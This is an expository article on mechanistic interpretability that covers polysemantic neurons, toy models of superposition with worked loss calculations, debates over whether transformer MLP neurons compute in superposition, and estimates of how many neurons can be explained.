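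Ablation would not decide between the two readings. Switching the neuron off should make the network worse at recognising both cats and cars, whether the neuron detects V shapes that later layers use or is an arbitrary mixture. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (what it does). To establish a role, the paper recommends stating the proposed operation and deriving predictions that rival accounts do not share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay as a whole little more than a hunch, but the essay's claim about the V neuron leads to predictions that anyone with a copy of the network can check.

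### Meanings connected in steps

Another of Cammarata's neurons, in a language model, first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself". The first two share letters and the last two share a meaning, but "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither. The neuron is polysemantic if having one meaning requires all its triggers to resemble one another, but not if each trigger only has to resemble the next.

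The second rule is lenient, because short steps can connect almost any two things. Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalization. 雷峰网 illustrates it with a neuron that might start with yellow rapeseed flowers, extend to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and end up responding to broccoli. Rapeseed and broccoli belong to the same genus, *Brassica*, so someone who saw only what the neuron responded to in the end could wrongly guess that the connection was botanical.

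Researchers can check such a chain against copies of the network saved during training. If the account of the "iy" neuron is right, in at least one copy the neuron should respond to "diy" but not yet to "do it yourself". Cammarata says that the idea first appeared in a 2021 paper he worked on, before he had watched neurons grow during training, and that it has since held up everywhere he has looked. But even a correct history doesn't make the finished neuron easy to predict. Someone who knows that it began with "iy" might expect it to respond to "Riyadh", but probably not to "do it yourself".

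Liu and colleagues use software to count a neuron's meanings. One language-model agent drafts a broad description of the passages that activate the neuron most, and a second breaks it into separate conditions. A clustering algorithm then groups similar conditions, and each group counts as one meaning. The average number of meanings ranged from 2.2 in one layer of Gemma-2-2B to 5.5 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A clustering rule that merged groups more readily would have found fewer meanings in the same neurons. The resulting descriptions also left much unexplained, as their predictions had average correlations of between 0.39 and 0.66 with the neurons' real activations, depending on the model and layer.

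Researchers can also sort a neuron's responses by the computations behind them. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) identified the circuit for each of a neuron's meanings and used these circuits to split the neuron into "virtual" neurons. Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's responses into modes, according to which components drive the neuron and how later components use its output, and treat similarity among the texts as secondary. Sorting by computation relies less on what a reader finds similar, but someone still has to decide how much two circuits must overlap to count as the same circuit. For example, an English idiom and its French equivalent reach a neuron through different words but may well produce the same output.

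### What activates a neuron and what it adds

The "John" neuron, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has two unrelated triggers but one effect, which is to help the model produce "John". The description that left out "John" came from a database covering every neuron in the model, presented in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). On automated measures, the database's descriptions are about as good as a human expert's. A description of what activates this neuron can be accurate and still omit "John", because the name may not have appeared in the text yet. Cammarata found the same problem with the Titanic neuron. Some of its uses seemed unrelated because "boat" was the next word and the tool had analyzed only the preceding text.

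Shone and Dunlap read the neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a method that translates a vector from inside a model into the concepts it represents. It uses a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that records how small changes in one list of numbers affect another, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy derivatives at some positions distort this average, and they describe an improved version of the J-lens that mostly discards them.

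In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This rate doesn't measure how varied a neuron's triggers are, because a neuron with fifty unrelated triggers would count as unmixed if its output vector stood for a single concept. By layer 28 of a 32-layer model, the main task left is to choose a word, so the John who wrote the fourth Gospel and the John in the name of a password cracker can arguably count as one concept there, since both call for the same word.

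The appropriate standard depends on what we use the neuron for. Someone who used the "John" neuron to detect conversations about password cracking would get false alarms from Bible study groups, so for that purpose the neuron has two meanings. For explaining why the model wrote "John", it has one meaning.

Even a clear contribution from a neuron may have no effect if later layers don't use it. Hu and colleagues distinguish the information researchers can find in a system from the information the system uses. In human vision, for example, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. To find out whether a model uses a neuron's contribution, researchers have to change it and check whether later computations change as they predicted.

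### Testing a common thread

Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. It is easy to think of a common thread. Both words end in "ado", and eastern Colorado lies on the Great Plains, where tornadoes are common. It is also possible that the two uses are unrelated. All three explanations fit what is already known, but they make different predictions about new text:

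| Would the neuron respond to this text? | Same ending | Same region | Unrelated uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe with avocado | Yes | No | No |
| A hailstorm in Kansas | No | Yes | No |
| A tornado in Bangladesh | Yes | No | Yes |

The researcher should write down the predictions first, then test them on texts that nobody used to find the explanation. Otherwise, someone who sees the neuron respond to "avocado" can revise the explanation to include spelling.

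A description can pass a test on new text and still miss one of a neuron's meanings. A judge model that had read Tigges and colleagues' descriptions could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is easy to tell apart from a passage about Colorado, and the test could hardly detect a rare mode. Suppose that half the test passages activate the neuron, and that 2% of those are about tornadoes. A judge whose description mentioned only Colorado would misclassify that 2%, lowering overall accuracy by just one percentage point. To find the second mode, researchers would need to test many more tornado passages than random sampling provides.

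Tigges and colleagues also asked for more precise predictions. A judge model used the descriptions to estimate a neuron's stronger activations token by token. These estimates undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone. This task is harder than telling passages apart because the description must indicate where in a passage the neuron responds and how strongly.

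Synthetic inputs test whether a description identifies something that activates the neuron. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They probably couldn't have done this with vague or mistaken descriptions. But success shows only that the description names one effective trigger. A page full of "iy" might strongly activate Cammarata's neuron without giving any hint of "do it yourself". Synthetic inputs can also separate causes that usually occur together. For example, a drawing of a bare V would test whether the cat-and-car neuron responds to that shape alone.

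Each of these tests needs a comparison with random directions, because in BERT random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did. If descriptions of random directions predicted new activations as well as descriptions of neurons did, both would be succeeding because of regularities in the text and in the model's activations as a whole, and we would have no reason to single out neurons. testingthewaters suggests that an explanation should also tell us more about what the model will do than we could guess by reading the prompt.

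## Superposition and the rival causes of mixed neurons

For several years, the leading explanation for why a neuron responds to unrelated things was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". The network stores each feature as a direction, which is a particular pattern of numbers across the layer. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and a neuron can contribute to several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements under certain conditions. Researchers now disagree about whether large language models also learn such arrangements in their neurons.

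### The toy model

Nobody knows for certain what the features of a real network are, so Elhage and colleagues made up their own. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A number is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Researchers call such features sparse, and many properties of text seem to be sparse too, since few sentences mention the Titanic. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a smaller list of m numbers, h, and then reconstruct the originals:

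h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written wᵢ, is the direction for feature i. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the network recovers each feature along the direction in which it stored it. The loss is the squared error for each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance Iᵢ and averaged over inputs:

L = average of Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − outputᵢ)²

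Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature i is

wᵢ · h = (wᵢ · wᵢ) xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, with j running over the other features

The sum on the right is interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with wᵢ. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but m dimensions allow only m such directions. If there are more than m features, the network can drop some of them or accept some interference.

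### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single hidden number. Each feature is independently active with probability p and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

One option is to keep the first feature and ignore the second, with W = [1, 0]. The bias can supply the best constant guess for the second feature, which is its mean, p/2. The expected squared error is then the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

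The other option is to give the features opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the features are 0.8 and 0, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and each is off by 0.3. Whenever both features are active, each output is off by the smaller of the two feature values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

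| Probability p that a feature is active | Cost of keeping one feature | Cost of storing both in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1067 | 0.2133 |
| 4/7 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Storing both features is better when p is below 4/7, and the advantage grows quickly as the features get rarer. The threshold also depends on the features' importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, storing them in opposite directions is better than dropping the second when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is 0.16 instead of 0.57.

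The ReLU is essential because without it, an input of 0.8 and 0 would produce outputs of 0.8 and −0.8 instead of 0.8 and 0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states that in this case every linear method of recovering the two features leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained. The total unexplained variance is then at least that of one whole feature, so a linear network gains nothing by representing both features instead of one. With the ReLU, the unexplained share is about 5% at p = 0.1 and 0.5% at p = 0.01.

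### More directions than dimensions

A space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√m in size. In the residual stream of Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.016, which puts the two directions within one degree of a right angle. One can prove with a simple probability argument that the space contains at least e^(mε²/4) directions whose dot products with one another are all below a tolerance ε in size. For 4,096 dimensions, this gives about 28,000 directions at a tolerance of 0.1 and more than 10¹⁷ at a tolerance of 0.2.

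A network with room for many feature directions cannot necessarily use them all at once. The interference on a given input depends mainly on how many features are active, not on how many the layer can store. If 100 features are active at full strength along random directions in Qwen3-8B's stream, their errors partly cancel, and the typical error in recovering one of them is √(100/4,096), or 0.16. In the worst case, the errors all have the same sign and add up to 1.6, which is larger than the feature itself. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to work for every combination of active features, the width must be nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations need a width only roughly proportional to that number, but a transformer layer computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear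 function rather than running such a search.

Interference may also make a network easier to fool. In the toy models, the output for one feature depends slightly on many others, so an attacker can make small changes to all of them that push the output in the same direction. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to extend this to real networks, because there are other explanations for why tiny changes fool those networks.

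### Why the arrangement changes suddenly

Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model with 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the model stored the five most important ones at right angles and did not represent the rest. As the features were made sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in opposite pairs, and gradually the more important ones did too.

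For an individual feature, the change is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension across a grid of sparsity levels and importances. The networks either ignored the second feature, stored it opposite the first or gave it the dimension to itself, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The worked case explains the sharp boundaries, because each arrangement's loss changes smoothly with p but the best arrangement switches from [1, 0] to [1, −1] where the two loss curves cross. The researchers call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

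With many features, further arrangements appear. The researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each of two features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions scores 1/2. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions, including 2/3 (three features forming a triangle in two dimensions), 2/5 (five forming a pentagon in two dimensions) and 3/4 (four forming a tetrahedron in three). Elhage and colleagues thought this tidy geometry was probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

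The networks represented features that often occur together differently from independent ones. They tended to put features that occur together at right angles, where they would not interfere, and to overlap features that rarely or never do. If there was too little room for two features that occur together, the network merged them into a single direction that represented their sum. Superposition therefore predicts that a neuron will often combine features that seldom appear in the same input, rather than a random selection, and these features may well look unrelated to a person.

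### Mixed neurons and superposition are different things

This first toy model has no neurons in its hidden layer, because no nonlinear function acts on the individual entries of h. If we rotate all the directions in W together, every entry changes but the output stays the same. The model demonstrates superposition, but it doesn't show that neurons have mixed meanings.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks with ReLU neurons in the hidden layer. In one experiment, the task was to compute the absolute value of each feature, which two neurons can do exactly:

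|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

With 100 features and 40 neurons, this method covers only 20 features. When the features were active often enough, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were rarely active, each neuron combined several, and the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Many of these neurons had one large weight for a main feature and smaller weights for others. They would look monosemantic to anyone who examined only their strongest activations, because the other features would show up only in weaker ones.

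Neurons can also be mixed when there are no more features than dimensions. Suppose two features are at right angles, but the layer stores them along axes that lie halfway between its two neurons:

neuron 1 = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

neuron 2 = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Both neurons respond to both features, but no information is lost. Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives x₁ exactly. A ReLU would cut off neuron 2's negative values, which favors aligning features with neurons, but a large enough bias avoids the cutoff by keeping both neurons positive. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) lists rotated features as a separate cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues define superposition without mentioning neurons. Their definition requires that feature directions overlap and that a single decoder of a specified kind can recover each feature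 to a specified accuracy.

How to undo the mixing depends on its cause. If the features are merely rotated, a layer with 1,000 neurons has a set of 1,000 axes that separates them perfectly, and the task is to find it. If the layer holds 5,000 features in superposition, no set of 1,000 axes can separate them perfectly.

Some calculations also call for neurons that look mixed. A network could multiply x by y using the identity

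xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

with some neurons approximating the first square and others the second. A researcher who varied one input at a time might conclude that a neuron had one meaning for x and another for y, when its job is to respond to their sum. Language adds a simpler confusion. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs which seem to express different concepts may share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may be detecting one word.

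### How training might divide up limited room

Scherlis and colleagues treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is 1 if no other feature overlaps with it, 1/2 if it is one of a pair with opposite vectors of equal length, and 0 if the network ignores it. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, a little extra capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions, because otherwise moving some capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss more for it than for the features that share dimensions when its capacity is 1. It gets no capacity if extra capacity would reduce the loss less for it than for those features even when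 its capacity is 0.

The researchers worked this out exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. The result depends on a feature's kurtosis k, which for a feature with a mean of zero is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its variance. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. A feature with importance above a cutoff λ, set by the total budget, gets a full dimension. One with importance below 2λ/(k − 1) gets nothing, and those in between share dimensions. If a feature is active with probability p and then takes a value spread evenly between −1 and 1, k is 1.8/p. At p = 0.1, features share if their importance is between 0.12λ and λ. At p = 0.01, the lower limit falls to 0.011λ. If p is 0.6 or more, k is at most 3 and no features share, however many the network has to leave out.

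This theory explains which features end up in superposition, so it refines the standard account more than it competes with it. It also implies that a shortage of dimensions is not enough to produce mixing. It doesn't determine whether the neurons are readable, because rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change any feature's capacity. A feature can therefore have a whole dimension to itself and still be spread over many neurons.

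### Mixing by accident

Lecomte and colleagues propose that neurons can become polysemantic even when they outnumber features. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises their result: because the starting weights are random, some features collide on the same neuron, and a constant fraction of these collisions can leave polysemantic neurons. Regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights or activations small) and noise during training can both contribute.

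Suppose a network has 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and training assigns each feature to the neuron it happened to be most strongly connected to at the start. Each of the 499,500 pairs of features has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so we should expect about 50 shared neurons, even though at least 9,000 neurons have no feature. Reducing the expected number of colliding pairs to one would take about 500,000 neurons. Training may do little to separate features that share a neuron. In the worked case, two sparse features with opposite signs in one dimension produce a loss of only p²/3, so moving them apart hardly reduces the loss.

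If accident were the main cause, retraining the same network from another random seed should produce different pairings. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report that polysemantic structures carry over between language models with different architectures and training, and that they reflect stable associations of meaning, though people can't fully make sense of them. This is evidence against pure accident but not against superposition in general, because the toy models also group features by how they occur together in the data, and different models learn from similar data.

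### Overgrown neurons and overfull layers

Cammarata offers a third account, based on vision models and on language models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks most neurons that look mixed have grown by recursive generalization, like the "iy" neuron, where each new thing the neuron responds to resembles something it already responded to. Superposition, by contrast, can combine things merely because they don't interfere with each other.

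He also argues that the last layers of InceptionV1 were messy because problems in the architecture made them overflow, and that weak tools for studying them made their neurons look even less coherent. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find, he saw that they had expanded to cover related concepts rather than arbitrary ones. He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron might cover many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

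This is the most direct test so far of what happens when a trained network has too few neurons, and the result differs from what superposition is supposed to produce. But the toy models couldn't have shown broader concepts of this kind. Their features are independent random numbers, so no two are similar enough for a network to merge them into a more general category. The closest they come is merging features that occur together. That could explain a neuron that combined wheels with windscreens, but it doesn't quite explain the car neuron, because different kinds of car seldom appear in the same photograph.

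The improved architecture is harder to interpret as evidence. It made the last layer readable without a larger model, so the original mixture can't have been an unavoidable result of having too few neurons for the data. But the improvements may have let earlier layers do more of the processing, leaving fewer features for the last layer to represent. In that case, crowding would still have caused the mixture, which is consistent with both accounts. They differ over which features share a crowded neuron. To tell them apart, researchers could collect things that are equally unlikely to appear alongside a neuron's main subject, and check whether the ones it responds to resemble that subject more than the others do. Superposition alone gives no reason to expect that they would.

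Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition, because they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Cammarata found them roughly as readable as ordinary models. If superposition caused much of the mixing in ordinary models, we might expect mixture-of-experts models to be noticeably more readable. But if the neurons in both are already as readable as he believes, there would be little room for a difference.

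### The car in the dog neurons

The idea of superposition predates the toy models. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in a later layer. *Zoom In* presented it as the example of superposition in a real network. Cammarata now says it was the only such circuit they published and the only one he ever saw.

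They thought that the network was storing the car information in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Suppose there are five dog neurons, and a car raises each of them to 0.4, while a dog of a particular breed raises just one of them to 1. The activations add up to 2 for the car and 1 for the dog. A later neuron that sums them and has a bias of −1.5 would activate for the car but not for the dog. The five neurons would then store a sixth feature without a sixth neuron.

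This requires a later neuron with the right weights to read the combination, and Cammarata says there isn't one. He now thinks the circuit shows ordinary generalisation and composition, and he knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

If he is right, the circuit is no longer evidence that InceptionV1 stores features in this way. The dog neurons still wouldn't be monosemantic, since the car feature feeds into them. The circuit might also still meet Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires only that some decoder can recover the features. A researcher might be able to build one for the dog neurons even if the network has none. But information that no later neuron recovers does little to explain what InceptionV1 does.

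The toy model results don't depend on this circuit, and many researchers still accept superposition. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that language models use superposition to fit in more circuits. But with Cammarata's correction, the argument for superposition from small artificial tasks has lost its best-known example from a real network.

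### Why the residual stream and the neurons may differ

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that typical transformers use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained networks close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors is probably not worthwhile. She also argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that a recent method for splitting a model's weights into components finds fewer active components than there are neurons.

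Interference is harder to tolerate in MLP neurons because they compute new features as well as passing on old ones. The best-studied example is a task called universal AND. The input is a list of m features that are each present or absent, and the network must work out, for every pair, whether both are present. One neuron can do this for one pair:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This is the same as the second neuron in the network that computes exclusive-or by counting. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so this method takes that many neurons, each with a single meaning.

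Hänni, Mendel and colleagues showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that far fewer neurons can be enough when few features are present at once. They connect each neuron to a random selection of features and give it a bias of −1, so that it activates when at least two of its features are present. To check whether a particular pair is present, they average the activations of all neurons connected to both features.

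Suppose there are 40,000 neurons, and each has a 5% chance of being connected to any given feature. A typical neuron is then connected to 50 of the 1,000 features and helps to detect the 1,225 pairs they form. About 100 neurons are connected to both features in any given pair. If only those two features are present, the average activation of these 100 neurons is exactly 1. If one of the two is present with one unrelated feature, about five of the 100 neurons are also connected to the unrelated feature and activate even though the pair is absent, so the average is 0.05 instead of 0. Each further unrelated feature adds another 0.05.

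With two or three features present, the 40,000 shared neurons can therefore replace 499,500 separate ones quite well. With ten present, the average error for a pair with only one of its features present rises to 0.45, nearly half of a true signal. With 100 present, keeping this error down to 0.1 would require reducing the chance of each connection to about 0.1%. It would then take about a million neurons for the two features in a pair to share even one on average, which is more than the 499,500 needed to give every pair its own neuron.

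Whether Linsefors is right about interference therefore depends on how many features are present at once. Nobody can count these in a language model without first agreeing on what its features are. The ablation test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives a hint. According to inneratom-ai, it kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts on every token. If several hundred neurons per layer matter at once and each carries at least one feature, the random design would work poorly. More careful designs could do better, for example by subtracting the average interference, and language models don't need to compute every possible pair.

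The proofs also concern limits that practical networks may not reach. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of present features, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m. But their formula contains the eighth power of log m, which is about five million when m is 1,000. This factor alone is about ten times the number of neurons in the method with one neuron for each pair. The example with 40,000 neurons needs fewer neurons because it allows larger errors for some pairs, whereas the proof covers every pair on every sufficiently sparse input.

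### Storing features is cheaper than computing them

The shape of a transformer supports Linsefors's second reason. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has three neurons for each dimension of the residual stream, and all the layers add to the same stream, so in total there are 108 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their output vectors couldn't all be at right angles to one another. Turner and colleagues similarly argue that perfectly clean components would still interfere with one another because they pass information through this narrow stream.

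Theory suggests that the two places differ in how much width superposition requires, as well as in how much they need superposition. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) constructed networks that compute m′ outputs with a number of neurons proportional to √m′ log m′, provided that at most two features are present in each input. For a million outputs, that is about 20,000 neurons, using a base-2 logarithm and a constant of 1. Shi and colleagues explain that the width also has a lower limit. For certain families of tasks, a fixed-depth network that can be set up to perform any task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the results.

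One of Adler and Shavit's tasks, rearranging a list of features, shows why. A layer that stores a million features needs a direction for each, and these directions can be random. But to rearrange the features into any chosen order, the network must also store that order in its weights. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, that requires at least 2.3 million weights, or a square table with about 1,500 rows and columns, no matter how the directions overlap.

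So there is good reason for a network to compress features more heavily in the residual stream than in its neurons, but the neurons may compress them too. In Adler and Shavit's construction, 20,000 neurons still produce a million outputs. A model may also benefit from representing far more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. Sharing neurons does the least harm when features are this rare.

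### Whether error correction pays

Small errors can grow as they pass through many layers. Hänni and colleagues describe extra layers that remove interference before it builds up. With these layers, a network of width d can in principle imitate a circuit of simple logical operations whose width is about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least when few features are present at each step. For a network of width 4,096, the circuit's width would be 262,144, or 64 times the network's.

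Linsefors claims that computing in superposition is not worth the layers needed to remove its errors. A layer that only removes errors computes nothing new. If every second layer of a 36-layer model did this, the other 18 would have to compute more than twice as much as they could with separate neurons for the model to gain anything. In theory, the construction allows far more than that in very large networks, but the logarithmic factors could cancel the gain at practical sizes.

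There is some evidence that real models suppress noise. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has plateaus on which small changes to its activations make little difference, and the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* suggests that error correction could explain them. But the same report found that the model is much less sensitive to changes in purely random directions than to changes in random directions matched to the statistics of its real activations. A network might instead be insensitive to kinds of change that never occur in its normal operation, without having any mechanism for correcting errors.

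### What trained networks have been shown to do

Linsefors's fourth reason is the only one based on measurements of a trained model. However, a layer that performs many more computations than it has neurons may still decompose into fewer components than neurons, because one component of the weights can include many computations. In the universal AND network, for example, we could treat all the weights leading from one input feature as one component. That would give 1,000 components for 40,000 neurons, although the network tests 499,500 pairs. The count also depends on whether the method finds rarely active components, which are the most likely to be in superposition.

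The theoretical constructions have a similar weakness as evidence for the other side. Hänni and colleagues proved that if a layer is wide enough, a suitable weighted sum can recover each answer to universal AND, even when the layer's weights are random. The information can therefore arise easily, but later layers still have to use it, as with the car and dog neurons. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), small networks trained on the same task formed dense circuits, with each answer drawing on neurons throughout the layer, instead of the sparse connections of the constructions. Training can thus produce a different form of neuron sharing on a task designed to require sharing, but ordinary text may require it less. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features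 of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate mixed activations. That result would be surprising if superposition had thoroughly mixed the features across neurons.

A remaining argument for superposition in MLPs is that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) showed how to build an MLP that stores F facts, without any training, using a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. Earlier work found that language models come close to this rate. If the constant were 1, a hundred million facts would need about 2.7 billion parameters, half as many as Qwen3-8B has in its neurons. That would be more than 200 facts for each neuron in the model.

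A model can retrieve a fact through a combination of neurons, so each neuron need not have 200 unrelated meanings. Qwen3-8B's neurons form almost 98 billion pairs, and a fact may involve many more than two neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A neuron for France and a neuron for capital cities could both help produce "Paris", and each could contribute to thousands of other facts while keeping its one meaning. This is still superposition if every fact counts as a feature, but not if the features are France and capital cities.

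## How many neurons can be explained

A neuron that mixed many unrelated features would have no short, accurate description. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure how many neurons have such a description. Their estimates range from under 2% to nearly all, partly because they studied different networks and defined "explanation" differently.

Two results from 2023 set low expectations for years. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues found good descriptions for 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the rater could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron. The figures from 2026 are far higher.

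| Source | What it examined | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Predictions based on a description correlate above 0.7 with the real activations | 1.7% of neurons |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Neurons of a one-layer language model | A human rater's score, out of 14 | Median score of 0 |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |
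| Cammarata | Last-layer neurons of retrained InceptionV1 networks | The neuron is easy to interpret | 99–100% of neurons |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | A judge model tells activating passages from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled contributions of neurons to the residual stream | The neuron does not contribute two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% of cases or more |

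These numbers measure different things. The 95% is the accuracy of a judge's yes-or-no answers, and the 99% is a share of occasions, so neither is the fraction of neurons that can be explained.

### Scoring a description by its predictions

Bills and colleagues scored a description by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Their method had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron activated strongly, together with each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description.
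2. GPT-4 then received only the description and estimated the neuron's activation on every token of ten other excerpts, five strongly activating and five random.
3. The score was the correlation ρ between the estimates and the real activations.

The square of ρ is the share of the variance in the real activations that the estimates account for, after the best rescaling. At a score of 0.7, the estimates therefore account for about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49), and 5,203 neurons scored above 0.7.

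Including strongly activating excerpts makes a high score easier to get. Suppose a neuron's activations average 3 in those excerpts, with a standard deviation of 3, and are zero in the random ones. A vague description might let GPT-4 recognise the activating excerpts but not the words that matter in them. If GPT-4 then guesses 3 for every token in the activating excerpts and 0 everywhere else, its guesses have a correlation of 0.58 with the real activations. On the random excerpts alone, only 732 neurons scored above 0.7. But that test makes a high score too hard to get, because five random excerpts contain only 320 tokens. A neuron that activates strongly on one token in 10,000 has about a 3% chance of doing so anywhere in them, so even a perfect description has little to predict.

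In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues challenged the scores. They treated a description as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the description and on no other text. For a neuron described as "names of ships", failing to activate on "Bismarck" would be one kind of error and activating on "iceberg" would be another. They also replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a different text to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied. Even the descriptions with the highest GPT-4 confidence had high error rates, and replacing the activations had little or none of the implied effect.

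The high error rates make such descriptions unreliable. The lack of causal effect is harder to interpret. If ten neurons all help a model to recognise ships, changing one may do almost nothing, even if its description is right.

Newer software writes better descriptions. Liu and colleagues built a system that compares a description's predictions with the neuron's real activations and then revises the description. It scored higher on three open models than methods that write a description only once. Still, its average correlations of 0.39 to 0.66 correspond to only about 15% to 44% of the variance. These averages are below the 2023 standard of 0.7, though the comparison is rough because the test texts differ. Even a neuron with a single plain meaning can be hard to predict. A neuron that detects ships might activate at 9 for "Titanic" and at 2 for "ferry", for reasons that a one-sentence description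 leaves out.

*Towards Monosemanticity* used a person's judgement instead of a correlation, and a score of 0 meant that the rater had no idea what the neuron responded to. Its network was unusual in having only one layer, with 512 neurons. Those neurons did all the MLP work, which a large model divides among dozens of layers, so the result may be a poor guide to neurons in larger models.

### One main job

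In Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2 to 4%. The model has 1.6 million neurons and so 3.3 million poles, which would leave 65,000 to 131,000 unexplained.

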